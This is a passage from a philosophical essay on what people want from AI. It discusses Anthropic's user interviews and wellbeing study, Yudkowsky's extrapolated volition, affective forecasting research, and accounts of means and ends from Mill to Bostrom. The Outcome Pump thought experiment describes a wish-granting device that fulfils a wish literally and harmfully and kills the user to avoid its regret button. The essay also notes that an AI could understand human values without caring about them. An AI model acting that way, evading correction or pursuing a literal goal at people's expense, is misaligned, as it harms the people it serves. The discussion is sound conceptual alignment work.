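Anthropic concludes that most of the visions "collapse into an underlying desire" for AI to help people live better and not simply work faster. Almost any set of wishes reflects a desire to live better, so that part of the conclusion is not very informative. The part about working faster is somewhat informative, since hardly anyone wants speed for its own sake and many interviewees say what they would do with the time saved.

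Suppose one person wants AI to help with their email, and another wants it to settle an old question in mathematics just to know the answer. Both think their lives would go better if they got their wish, provided that "better" can include knowing things. It is hard to think of a wish that would have counted against the conclusion that people want better lives, except one purely for other people's benefit. Even then, one could reply that the person wants others to live better.

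People's answers converge higher up the ladder because the words get vaguer. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues describe the maps that researchers draw from ladders as funnelling many attributes into a small set of values. Some of that may reflect real agreement. But people who give the same answer on one rung can give different answers on the next. An entrepreneur in Honduras wanted financial independence to relax while AI built the wealth. A Korean respondent wanted money to look after their parents in retirement, and Anthropic noticed that people in East Asia often connected financial independence with family obligations in this way. The two want the same thing from AI for quite different reasons, and their answers match again only at "live better", which is broad enough to include both.

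The vagueness of the shared desire matters when someone tries to act on it. An AI system that finished whole projects unasked would be close to what the Honduran entrepreneur originally wished for. But it would remove the part that the developer who wanted to be the conductor cares about. As he said in his interview, "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?" In the formal model, their utility functions rank this outcome in opposite ways. Describing both as people who want to live better doesn't change either ranking, so a designer would have to go back to their more specific wishes to find out what to build.

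The intermediate answers, such as "leave work at five" and "direct the project myself," are more useful because they are concrete enough for two people to disagree about and for a designer to get wrong. To find out how much people's ends overlap, researchers could ask them to choose between outcomes like these when they conflict, for example between a finished project they had no part in and a slower one they directed.

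### Whether the ladder holds up in practice

After the interviews, Anthropic announced a study of whether Claude was making people's lives better in the ways they wanted. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September about their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships.

If people commonly spent the time AI saved them with others, their relationships might show it. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, reports no significant change in how people rated their relationships over the six months. Of the four measures, only capability changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Of 578 people interviewed about relationships, 48% thought AI had not changed theirs. Another 13% thought it had made them more capable, changed how others saw them or let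 them do more for others, and 7% had begun asking AI for help when they would otherwise have asked a person.

The amount people used Claude.ai barely correlated with any of the four measures. How deliberately they used AI correlated more strongly, at 0.36 with self-knowledge and 0.29 with relationships. Agreement with two statements about deliberate use, that they controlled how much they used AI and that using it was a considered choice, fell significantly between March and September. This is consistent with the fear of losing autonomy.

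None of this shows that AI fails to deliver what people hope for, because the participants were already users in March and may have gained their free evenings before the study began. There was also no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) also reports outside criticism. The public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem objected that Anthropic could easily have used validated measures, and doubted whether the results would generalise beyond the sample. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pointed to the conflict of interest but said the results matched his own observations.

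A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence about the link between saving time and contact with other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

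So the middle of the email ladder may be wrong for some people. AI might save them an hour but also remove a few of the conversations that came with the work. The experiment's results are averages, and a parent who now gets home before bedtime may be an exception. Laddering would not have revealed the problem, because people can only report the links they believe in.

### Mostly disclosure

Of the three kinds of shift, the interviews at best document disclosure. The interviewer gave people no new facts and no arguments against their wishes. It took each wish for granted and asked what it would make possible. In Anthropic's own examples, people still want the efficiency and also say what they want it for, although Anthropic writes that automating email "became, in actuality" a desire for time with family, as if one wish had replaced the other.

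Some of these answers are fairly convincing because they describe what people had already done with the time they saved. The office worker in Colombia had cooked with their mother, and a software engineer in Mexico was leaving work on time to pick up the children and play with them. Such behavior is better evidence of what people wanted than a hope they name on request. When people only name a hope, the question may have produced the answer, especially if the interviewer suggested the purpose. Researchers could test this by asking the same people the same questions a few weeks later, with different prompts, and seeing whether they name the same ends.

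Showing that reflection corrects people's choice of means would require evidence that they came to want a different route. In two of the three published interviews, Claude asked why AI was better than other approaches the person might have tried, but the question was about something AI had already helped with, and both people gave reasons for preferring AI. A former butcher in Chile did describe a change of ends, saying that money had drawn them to build a business with AI but that they now wanted to see it work and help people. That sounds like a real change, but it seems to have come from building the business rather than from the interview.

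The interviews therefore support the claim that people's first answers name means rather than ends, but only for an unknown share of people. They provide little evidence on whether reflection would change those answers. In one case, the developer who wanted to be the conductor reread his transcript three months later, after using AI every day, and was surprised by how little his thinking had changed.

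## How better information corrects a wish while its end stays the same

The interviews gave little sign that more thought would change what people want from AI. A better argument that reflection would change their wishes doesn't depend on interviews. As in the case of fixed hours and automated email, a means can be judged by whether it serves the person's own end. So a helper who corrects a mistaken choice of means needs to know better than the person which means serve that end, but doesn't need to know better what matters.

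### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, A and B. Exactly one contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but in a sense he also wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*.

The helper could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Yudkowsky doesn't pick one. He rejects only the reply that Fred asked for box A and got it, so there is no problem. He describes the problem in four ways:

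- Fred would be disappointed with box A and happier with box B.
- If Fred took box A, he would predictably wish he had taken B, whereas if he took B he would be satisfied.
- Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and chose A only because he guessed that A was that box.
- If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

All four give the same answer here, which is part of why the example is so convincing, but in other cases they can differ. The two about disappointment and regret depend on how Fred feels afterwards, and people can end up satisfied for reasons that have little to do with getting what they wanted. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, found that photography students who could change their minds about which prints to keep liked their prints less than students who couldn't. The students had not expected this to matter. If later satisfaction were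 the whole test, a helper could improve Fred's score by giving him either box and making the choice final.

Describing Fred's wish as a wish for the box with the diamond avoids this problem because it refers to what he wants now. It also corrects only the means. In the formal model, Fred's probabilities P are wrong and his utilities U stay the same. Describing the wish as what he would have chosen also allows for changes in ends, because new knowledge can change what a person wants for its own sake, as with the woman who tasted the turmeric soup.

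### From one missing fact to a better self

Yudkowsky's larger proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), applies the idea to everyone at once. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should find out what humanity would want under certain improved conditions and act where those wishes agree. He states the conditions in four short clauses.

The case of the boxes illustrates "knew more". For "thought faster", he imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. They need no new facts, only time to work out what follows from what they already know. In both examples the end, a diamond or a banana, stays the same.

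Yudkowsky illustrates the clause "were more the people we wished we were" with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

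People develop by talking and living with others, so "had grown up farther together" means that the AI should include those influences when it works out what people would want, rather than model each person making every decision alone. It should especially include the influences that make people nicer. It may leave out others, such as the search for the most appealing trashy talk show (Yudkowsky's example).

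These last two clauses go beyond correcting means. The Steve case is partly ordinary correction, since Fred is mistaken about his own motive and might drop the plan if he learned the truth, as he would drop box A. But the AI also works out what Fred would want if he felt less hatred, and so removes a desire he really has. Another of his desires, to be someone who doesn't kill out of hatred, justifies this. The verdict about Steve is surely right, but it requires a judgement about which of Fred's desires should overrule the others. The diamond example can't support such a judgement because it doesn't require one.

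Yudkowsky offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, it might only be possible to say that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a volition at a short distance once you heard the explanation. One at a medium distance would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument, and you would find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

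When Fred is choosing between the boxes, his volition has hardly any of the three. Yudkowsky then turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what code he would want a well-behaved AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, his answer might depend on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. The question of what Fred would want if he knew more, which was nearly trivial for the boxes, may have no single answer here.

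Wishes about AI can fall anywhere between these extremes. Telling someone that their employer will fill any time saved with more work is close to telling Fred where the diamond is. Telling them they would care less about their career after a few years of philosophy is at best a medium-distance claim, with a lot of spread. Yudkowsky warns people not to go beyond short distances on a friend's behalf, but thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence.

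The word "coherent" adds a further condition. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so the method isn't a simple majority vote. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes but not filling everyone's life with them. Later in the same essay, he removes these rules from the AI's starting design and treats them as features that people might choose to add.

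A more recent account, Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the individual part to three improvements: knowing more, considering arguments further, and understanding oneself better, with some added self-control. It describes CEV as far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI. It also gives a more everyday version of the boxes example, in which a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think they would want it if they had seen inside.

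Even this small correction relies on a guess about the friend's end. Lemonade is a good substitute if they are thirsty, but not if they are making an orange cake. You could know everything about the refrigerator and still not know which is the case.

### What a wish leaves out

Fred's request fails because he has a false belief. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another Yudkowsky essay, a wish fails even though the wisher is right about where everything is and what needs to happen.

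The essay imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which doesn't understand English or anything else. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so the user experiences only the history in which it did. The user can also make some outcomes more likely than others by giving each its own probability of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

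In a thought experiment, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. You show the Outcome Pump her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device has an emergency regret button, but it strongly avoids any future in which someone presses it, so a burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button.

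The button illustrates the trouble with judging help by later regret, because the device avoids the recorded sign of regret but not the things you would regret.

"Get my mother out of the building" sounds safe because people normally say it to other people. A human rescuer shares so many of your values that neither of you considers blowing up the building. The instruction to the device specifies only distance, but you also wanted your mother to be alive, unhurt and not traumatised, to remain in touch with her family, and preferably not to be saved at the cost of the dog's life. You can't list in advance every value that might matter, because you can't foresee every route the device might take. The essay concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A safe genie would have to share all your criteria, and then you wouldn't need to make a wish.

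Giving an AI a single end is no safer than giving it a means. Distance from the building was only a means, and your mother's life was much closer to an end, but if you had asked the Outcome Pump to keep her alive, it could have left her alive and terribly burned. If the email user from the first section asked the Pump for as many evenings with their family as possible, it could get them fired.

The essay gives a reason to interpret each wish in light of everything else the person cares about, and the means they name are useful evidence of what else they care about. Someone who asks for automated email presumably wants to keep the job that the email comes with. An AI that ignored the request and considered only the end, "time with family", would miss this.

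In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. The essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. That complexity matters for what it would take to make an AI *want* the right things. A superintelligence could predict that the explosion would horrify you and still not care.

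The argument about how a helper should handle Fred's mistaken request assumes that the helper wants Fred to get what he is after. An AI could understand people well enough to spot the mistake without wanting that.

### Wanting things we turn out not to like

Psychologists have studied in detail one kind of belief about means that can be mistaken, the *affective forecast*, which is a prediction of how happy something will make us. *Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2000) defines wanting as a prediction of liking. That prediction can be wrong, and people have "miswanted" when they get what they wanted and don't like it.

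Gilbert and Wilson describe three ways people misjudge what they will like. People may imagine the wrong event, such as a dull cocktail party when the real one has cheap beer and hula hoops. They may have the wrong theory about themselves. In one experiment, volunteers who chose snacks in advance for three consecutive Mondays tended to include their second favourite for variety, and were disappointed on the day they got it. People may also mistake the source of a feeling, as when someone cheerful about a relative's recovery thinks the feeling is about the circus and buys expensive tickets.

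A wish for an email assistant could be mistaken in the same ways. A person might picture an empty inbox but not the half hour spent checking drafts, overestimate how much they dislike writing to colleagues, or ask for one only because they've had a bad day.

*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes an experiment in which college students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the dormitory to make a large difference to their overall happiness, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) reports that predicted and actual happiness differed by about one standard deviation in the two dormitory studies (1.01 and 1.00).

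Wilson and Gilbert attribute such errors partly to *focalism*, the tendency to think about an event and forget how much else will occupy us. A little reflection can reduce this mistake. When researchers asked football fans to think carefully about what else would demand their attention after a game, the fans made more moderate predictions about how a win or loss would affect their happiness.

Levine and colleagues argue that part of the error comes from how researchers ask the question. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the event, they report how happy they are in general, in answer to a question that doesn't mention the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about their feelings towards the event. In one of their studies, 75% of those who answered the general question about a future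 election said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when they thought about the result.

The size of the error depends heavily on what researchers ask. Before the 2008 US presidential election, students who supported John McCain predicted that they would be unhappy if Barack Obama won. Researchers later asked some of them how happy they were in general, and these students were happier than predicted by 1.44 standard deviations. Among those asked how happy they were about Obama's election, the error was only 0.05 standard deviations. A meta-analysis of 84 studies, with 9,870 participants, found a similar pattern. The average overestimate was 0.80 in studies that asked about general feelings after a delay, as the dormitory studies did, and −0.01 in studies that asked about the event itself straight after it.

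Wilson and Gilbert rejected this in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), objecting that the meta-analysis left out many contrary studies, misclassified some of those it included, and combined conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. The reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013), defends the coding and finds the same overall pattern after excluding the disputed conditions.

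It also reports a new experiment in which people who had read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read it averaged 4.33 immediately afterwards, which was not significantly lower. Another group, who watched a neutral video for two minutes before answering, averaged only 2.93, so the forecasts were about right for the moment of reading but much too high soon after.

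Later work mostly fits this narrower picture. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) followed 643 students awaiting exam grades and 706 US citizens around the 2016 election. People predicted the intensity of their feelings about the event fairly well but overestimated how often they would have those feelings and how much the event would affect their mood. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction with their actual satisfaction five years later. Moving into a home they had bought was associated with higher satisfaction, but buyers overestimated the long-term gain.

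Someone who wants AI to give them free evenings can therefore probably judge well how much they would enjoy dinner with their children. They are more likely to misjudge how much happier those dinners would make them on an ordinary morning a year later. That error is a reason to change the wish only if they want the evenings in order to be happier in general.

If we define wanting as predicting what we will like, we miss this condition, because we treat a person's own good feelings as the end of every wish. In another finding from *Miswanting*, voters in an election for governor expected to be happier a month later if their candidate won, but supporters of the winner and the loser were both as happy then as they had been before the vote. Hardly any voter would conclude that it didn't matter who became governor. They may have been wrong about their mood, but many of them presumably wanted a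 particular governor for the sake of schools or taxes, and information about their mood doesn't correct that wish.

### A wish that flips and one that stands

Suppose an accountant wants an AI that would double her output because she thinks it has a 0.8 chance of freeing 10 hours a week, or 8 expected hours. She could instead have an AI that handles messages after working hours, with a 0.7 chance of freeing 6 hours, or 4.2 expected hours. If she values every free hour equally, she should ask for the AI that doubles her output.

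Then she learns that her firm will raise the quotas of anyone who produces more. She now puts the chance that doubled output will free her time at 0.2, which gives 2 expected hours, so she wants the message handler instead. Her wish changes only if the chance falls below 0.42, so milder news that lowered it to 0.5 would not have changed her request.

Her colleague has the same beliefs and makes the same first request, but he also enjoys getting a lot of good work done. He values doubling his output for its own sake as much as he values 3 free hours a week, and the AI would certainly double it.

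| | Before the news | After the news | After the news, if output is also an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that doubles output | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| AI that handles messages | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 4.2 |

The colleague's wish stands, and would stand for any value above 2.2 hours, so output doesn't have to matter to him nearly as much as free time does. An AI system that knew about the quotas and assumed that everyone wants output only as a means would give both of them the message handler. It would be right about the accountant but wrong about her colleague, even though it had better information about the firm than either of them.

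The news about quotas changed the 0.8 but not the 3. A long illness or a good argument might still lead the colleague to care less about output, which would lower his score for the first AI. But that would be a change of ends, and the reasoning about Fred can't show that it would be an improvement, because box B was the better choice only because Fred already wanted the diamond. Philosophers who hold full-information theories, which identify a person's good with what that person would want if they knew everything relevant, need a separate argument for preferring the colleague's later ends to his earlier ones.

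## Wishes that are already ends, and means that become ends

The accountant's colleague in the last example wanted more output partly for its own sake. If many people are like him, the first-answer claim has a problem, because people who ask for help with work may already be naming an end, and reflection would uncover no further goal. People might also want mastery, money, control or independence for their own sake. Philosophers and psychologists have given several accounts of how people come to want things this way, and we can apply each to a wish about AI.

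### How a means turns into an end

The philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. Yet he admitted that people often want money for its own sake. Money starts out no more attractive than a pile of shiny pebbles, but because it helps people get almost everything else, they come to associate it with those things and may end up wanting it more than any of them. He noticed that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires it could satisfy fade.

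Mill thought the same happens with power, fame and virtue. He fitted these cases into his theory by saying that the thing desired, such as money, has become part of the person's happiness, much as music or health can be. Simply having it makes them happy, and lacking it makes them unhappy.

The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this move in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asked whether the actual coins were supposed to be part of a pleasant feeling. He thought Mill had rescued the theory by treating a means to an end as part of that end. This is a serious objection to the claim that happiness is the only end, but not to the observation that some people want money for itself. If Moore is right, those people have an end other than happiness.

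Suppose a woman with a large pension and no debts wants AI to manage her investments. An interviewer asks why, and she says it makes her happy to see her savings grow. On a ladder, happiness would be the top rung and the savings a means to it. On Mill's account, the growing savings are part of her happiness, so the interviewer hasn't found anything further that she wants. A rough check, based on the pattern Mill noticed, is whether she still wants the savings to grow when there is nothing left she would like to buy or give away. If she does, they are probably an end for her. Someone who wants AI to help them pay the rent still wants money for what it buys.

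The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued more generally, in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, that adult motives grow out of something like instincts but stop depending on them. Many psychologists of the time thought every adult motive still served a few instincts, so that a concert artist's devotion to music might really be a form of self-assertion. In one of Allport's examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea years later, when he is a rich banker. In another, a good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job even if careful work now costs him money.

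*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who is about to drive to a shop for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. They no longer have any reason to drive, get into the car or pick up their keys. Allport's banker is like a driver who still wants to go for the drive after hearing the news.

So why someone first wanted something is weak evidence of why they want it now. A lawyer who says she went into law for the money may now have other reasons for wanting AI to help her write better arguments. The former butcher in Chile, whose motive had moved from income to the work itself, seems to be an example.

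Allport narrowed his claim to answer an objection he took from the psychologist William McDougall, that most habits never turn into motives. People walk and get dressed thousands of times without coming to want to do so for its own sake. Allport replied that a skill motivates a person only while they are still perfecting it. A new driver is keen to drive, but once driving is automatic, it goes back to being a way of getting somewhere. Art, science and the best kinds of craftsmanship never become automatic, because there is always something left to improve.

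This implies that people would be happy to hand AI the parts of their work they have fully mastered, but reluctant to hand over the parts they are still getting better at. A translator might never miss writing invoices but might well miss looking for the right word. People would also be happy to hand over routine email, since few are still getting better at writing it.

Much of Allport's evidence is anecdotal, and some of the rest shows that a worthless motive can persist. In one experiment, a researcher put an irritating solution on rats' ears. A month later, the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than usual, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Allport used the same principle to explain phobias and nervous tics, which often persist even after patients learn how they started.

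The first section's test could therefore mistake a habit for an end. Someone who can't stop checking their work email might keep checking it after winning the lottery and resigning, yet see no reason to. Mill also observed that habit can keep us doing things we no longer want. So, as Tenen's account suggests, when a wish persists we should also ask whether the person sees a reason for it beyond the discomfort of stopping.

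### Ends that people revise and ends that they need

The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that people have a fixed list of ends. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrowed a story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on burn down a house whenever they want pork. They have settled on their end without considering what it takes to get it. Dewey thought an end is a provisional plan, and that people find out whether it is worth having partly by finding out what the means involve.

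Suppose someone wants AI to help her finish a novel. It drafts several good chapters, and she finds that she cares less and less about the finished book. She might say that writing was her end all along, in which case the experience disclosed an end she already had. Dewey's account suggests that she may instead have had no settled view about whether she wanted to write or to have written until AI made it possible to have the book without writing it.

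An activity can also go from being a means to being an end. Dewey argues in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), that students should at some point enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, just as they should poetry. He adds that a student who never does will get less out of arithmetic as a tool.

*On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* describes how its writer, when friends who took the concept seriously asked for her terminal goals, stammered something and then went away to try to come up with some. If everybody carried around a list of ends, she should have been able to name some fairly easily. Her difficulty is what we would expect if at least some ends form only when a choice requires them, but she is only one person, and people can have ends that they struggle to put into words.

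Dewey's view still lets us distinguish means from ends at any given moment. Wanting to write is different from wanting to have a book to sell. The formal model can also handle the novelist if we describe the outcomes more fully, so that "a novel I wrote" and "a novel AI wrote" get separate utilities. But the model can't guarantee that U will stay the same while she learns more about P. If people's ends change as they discover what their means are like, even a list they draw up carefully this year may be out of date once AI has changed how they work.

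Harry Frankfurt argued in his 1992 essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* that having ends is itself useful, because people need to do things that have a point, and nothing they did would have a point without something to aim at.

A retired engineer might want AI to help him restore an old motorcycle. Getting it running is his end, but that end also gives him a reason to go into the garage every morning, hunt for parts and learn to weld. If an AI system had the motorcycle delivered fully restored tomorrow, he would achieve his end but lose most of the benefit of pursuing it. Asking him what the motorcycle is for wouldn't reveal this, because the benefit comes from the work of restoring it.

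*Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) includes a sad example of life without such aims. In 1791, Maria von Herbert, a young student of Immanuel Kant's philosophy, wrote to Kant after a love affair had ended. In a second letter, she told him that morality demanded too little of her, that nothing attracted her any more, and that boredom was making her life intolerable. Grief or depression may explain her state better than any theory about ends. Still, she had few needs that a helper could have met, and she asked Kant for something to fill the emptiness.

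An end that someone adopts to escape boredom looks like a means of escaping boredom. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, solves this puzzle by separating a person's reasons for choosing an end from their reasons for pursuing it. Kate, a teenager, wants to settle on a career, and partly for that reason decides to become a surgeon. Years later, she practises surgery for its own sake. She isn't doing it to settle on a career, because she achieved that aim long ago. If she had gone into surgery only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to continue.

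Schmidtz calls an aim like Kate's original one a *maieutic end*, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring other ends. "Help me work out what to do with my life" is a wish of this type that people could easily bring to an AI system. Careful thought might well satisfy it by giving the person a new end, even if they had no existing one to discover.

MacIver (2025) suggests that we sometimes also work in the opposite direction, starting with means we would like to use and looking for an end to suit them. MacIver, for example, is a writer with a store of anecdotes and no use for them. Anyone who has opened a new AI tool and wondered what to make with it has done the same.

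People may need a purpose less than all this implies. O'Connor (2013), in *Idleness, Usefulness and Self-Constitution*, defends idleness, which he describes as drifting without a goal, producing nothing, and usually enjoying it. Kant argued that no rational person could want everyone to neglect their talents. O'Connor replies that what counts as a useful talent depends on the society one lives in, so reason alone can't condemn the idler. He also objects to Frankfurt's view of a person as someone who guides their life by what they care about, because it leaves no room for idle hours as a worthwhile part of life. Dewey also thought that activity needs no goal to start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he pointed to children, who are constantly moving even when they achieve nothing by it.

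For some people, a free Sunday afternoon may be an end in itself. Someone who wants AI to do the shopping so that they can lie on the sofa may have no further reason for wanting to lie there.

### Wanting something for its own sake, on conditions

A miser values money for its own sake, although money is valuable only for what it does. Christine Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that whether we value something as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its value comes from the thing itself or from somewhere else. Money can therefore be an end for someone even though it has no value in itself. As Langton explains, the first question is about how people value things and the second is about how things have value. The answers can also differ when a thing has value that nobody recognizes, as with penicillin, which was useful for thousands of years before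 anyone valued it.

The first-answer claim is about what people want. Proving that money is worthless in itself would show that the miser is foolish, but he could still want it for its own sake. Such a proof might matter to the weight claim, which requires a view about which wishes are good.

Korsgaard's distinction also allows for ends whose value depends on conditions. In her reading of Kant, happiness is good as an end, but only because a person of good will chooses it. Langton disputes this reading and thinks Kant's main condition was that the person deserves to be happy. On both readings, happiness can be an end for someone even though its value depends on something else.

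An everyday version matters more for AI. A father likes to help his daughter with her homework. He wouldn't want to if she had no homework or didn't need help. But he would be sorry if an AI tutor took over, even if she learned just as much, so his help isn't merely a means to finished homework. He values helping her for its own sake, on condition that she needs it. If an AI tutor meets that need, there is no longer any point in his helping.

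People can even value a tool for itself because it is useful. Tenen describes cyclists who admire a racing bike for the sleek design that makes it fast. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002) argues in *Instrumental Values* that if usefulness is a kind of value at all, useful things are valuable for their own sake because of what they can bring about. A programmer might value a beautifully made coding assistant this way. Most people who ask for a faster assistant probably don't, since they would switch to another one if it were faster.

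### Things that have always come together

All these accounts make it plausible that work or money can be an end for someone. They don't show that it is one for a particular person who says so, and Gloor's warning about means that regularly accompany ends is a good reason to doubt such claims.

Gloor uses thought experiments to separate means from ends. Most people call knowledge good, for example, but he thinks its value becomes doubtful once we imagine knowledge that makes nobody happier and serves no one's interests. Someone who loves mathematics may still disagree after considering this case. Gloor also thinks it can be useful in practice to treat a means as an end. When an end is hard to measure, it can help to pursue something measurable that usually comes with it, as long as we stop once the two no longer occur together.

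Output at work is an example of such a stand-in. Before AI, a person who produced a lot of good reports had usually understood the subject, used their skills and helped whoever needed the reports, so they had no reason to ask which of these they cared about. With AI, someone can produce the reports without doing any of the rest. If they still want to produce as many as possible, they may be making Gloor's mistake.

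Mill and Gloor both start from the fact that a means and an end keep occurring together. Gloor thinks this leads people to believe wrongly that they want the means for itself, while Mill thinks it can make them actually want it for itself. Both would expect a person to be strongly attached to their work and to insist that it matters in its own right. Their predictions should differ only once the person sees that the end can now be achieved without the means. The person would then lose interest in the means if Gloor is right, but still want it if Mill is right.

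Thought experiments are an imperfect way to tell ends from means. People may carry their ordinary attitudes into an imagined case where the reasons for them no longer apply, and habits can outlast their reasons in real life too. A conditional end like the father's can also look like a means, because it disappears when the thought experiment removes its condition. Refusing every substitute doesn't prove that someone wants a thing as an end, either. Tenen imagines Candace, who loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. She would accept no other ring, but she wants this one back only for her partner's sake.

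### Doing a job well when AI does it better

Suppose a translator says, "I want to do my job well", in a world where AI translates better than she does, and she will keep her salary and her colleagues' respect whatever happens. Doing the job well used to give her clients accurate translations. It also gave her the pleasure of good work, a chance to use her skill, and the knowledge that her clients needed her. Thought experiments can separate these benefits.

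Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), separates the pleasure from the work. Scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose your experiences in advance, and in the tank you would believe they were real. Nozick thought we would have good reason to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

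The machine could give the translator a brilliant career with grateful clients who don't exist. If she turns it down, she wants more than the feeling of doing her job well. But she might also have other motives for refusing. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half preferred to stay. So part of the reluctance to enter the machine may be a preference for the life one already has. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the rest would have given up the only life they knew for an unknown real one.

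Nozick also imagined a *result machine*, which would bring about in the real world any result you would have brought about yourself. This is much closer to what AI offers the translator. Her clients get their contracts in perfect English without her having to do anything. If accurate translations were all she cared about, she should be delighted, and her wish to do the job well was a means. If she feels something is missing, she wanted to do at least some of the translating herself.

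The translator could then carry on for pleasure, or to keep her mind sharp. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would become of such plans in a "solved world", where technology can do almost everything better than people can. Exercise and study would lose their practical purpose along with jobs, because a pill could keep people healthy and a machine might be able to put knowledge straight into their brains. The translator wouldn't need to translate to keep her mind sharp either.

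Bostrom thinks a good deal would still remain. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer aims to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that carried the ball there would not help. The translator could likewise set out to translate a poem unaided, which by definition no AI can do for her.

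People seem to adopt purposes like this readily. Schmidtz counts wanting to be good at what we do among the ends that most of us never chose, and cites the observation that people invent trivial goals for the satisfaction of achieving them properly. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players for decades, yet millions of people still try to play chess well. But chess was always a game, and few clerks kept adding columns of figures for fun after machines took over arithmetic. Allport's amendment might explain the difference, since no one masters chess as completely as a clerk can master addition.

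If the translator wanted to use and improve her skill, her wish can survive in a world where AI translates better than she does, as long as "well" means as well as she can, not as well as anyone could. If she wanted her clients to need her, translating the poem won't satisfy that wish. In that case, like the father with the homework, she valued doing something only if someone needed it, and her clients no longer need her to translate.

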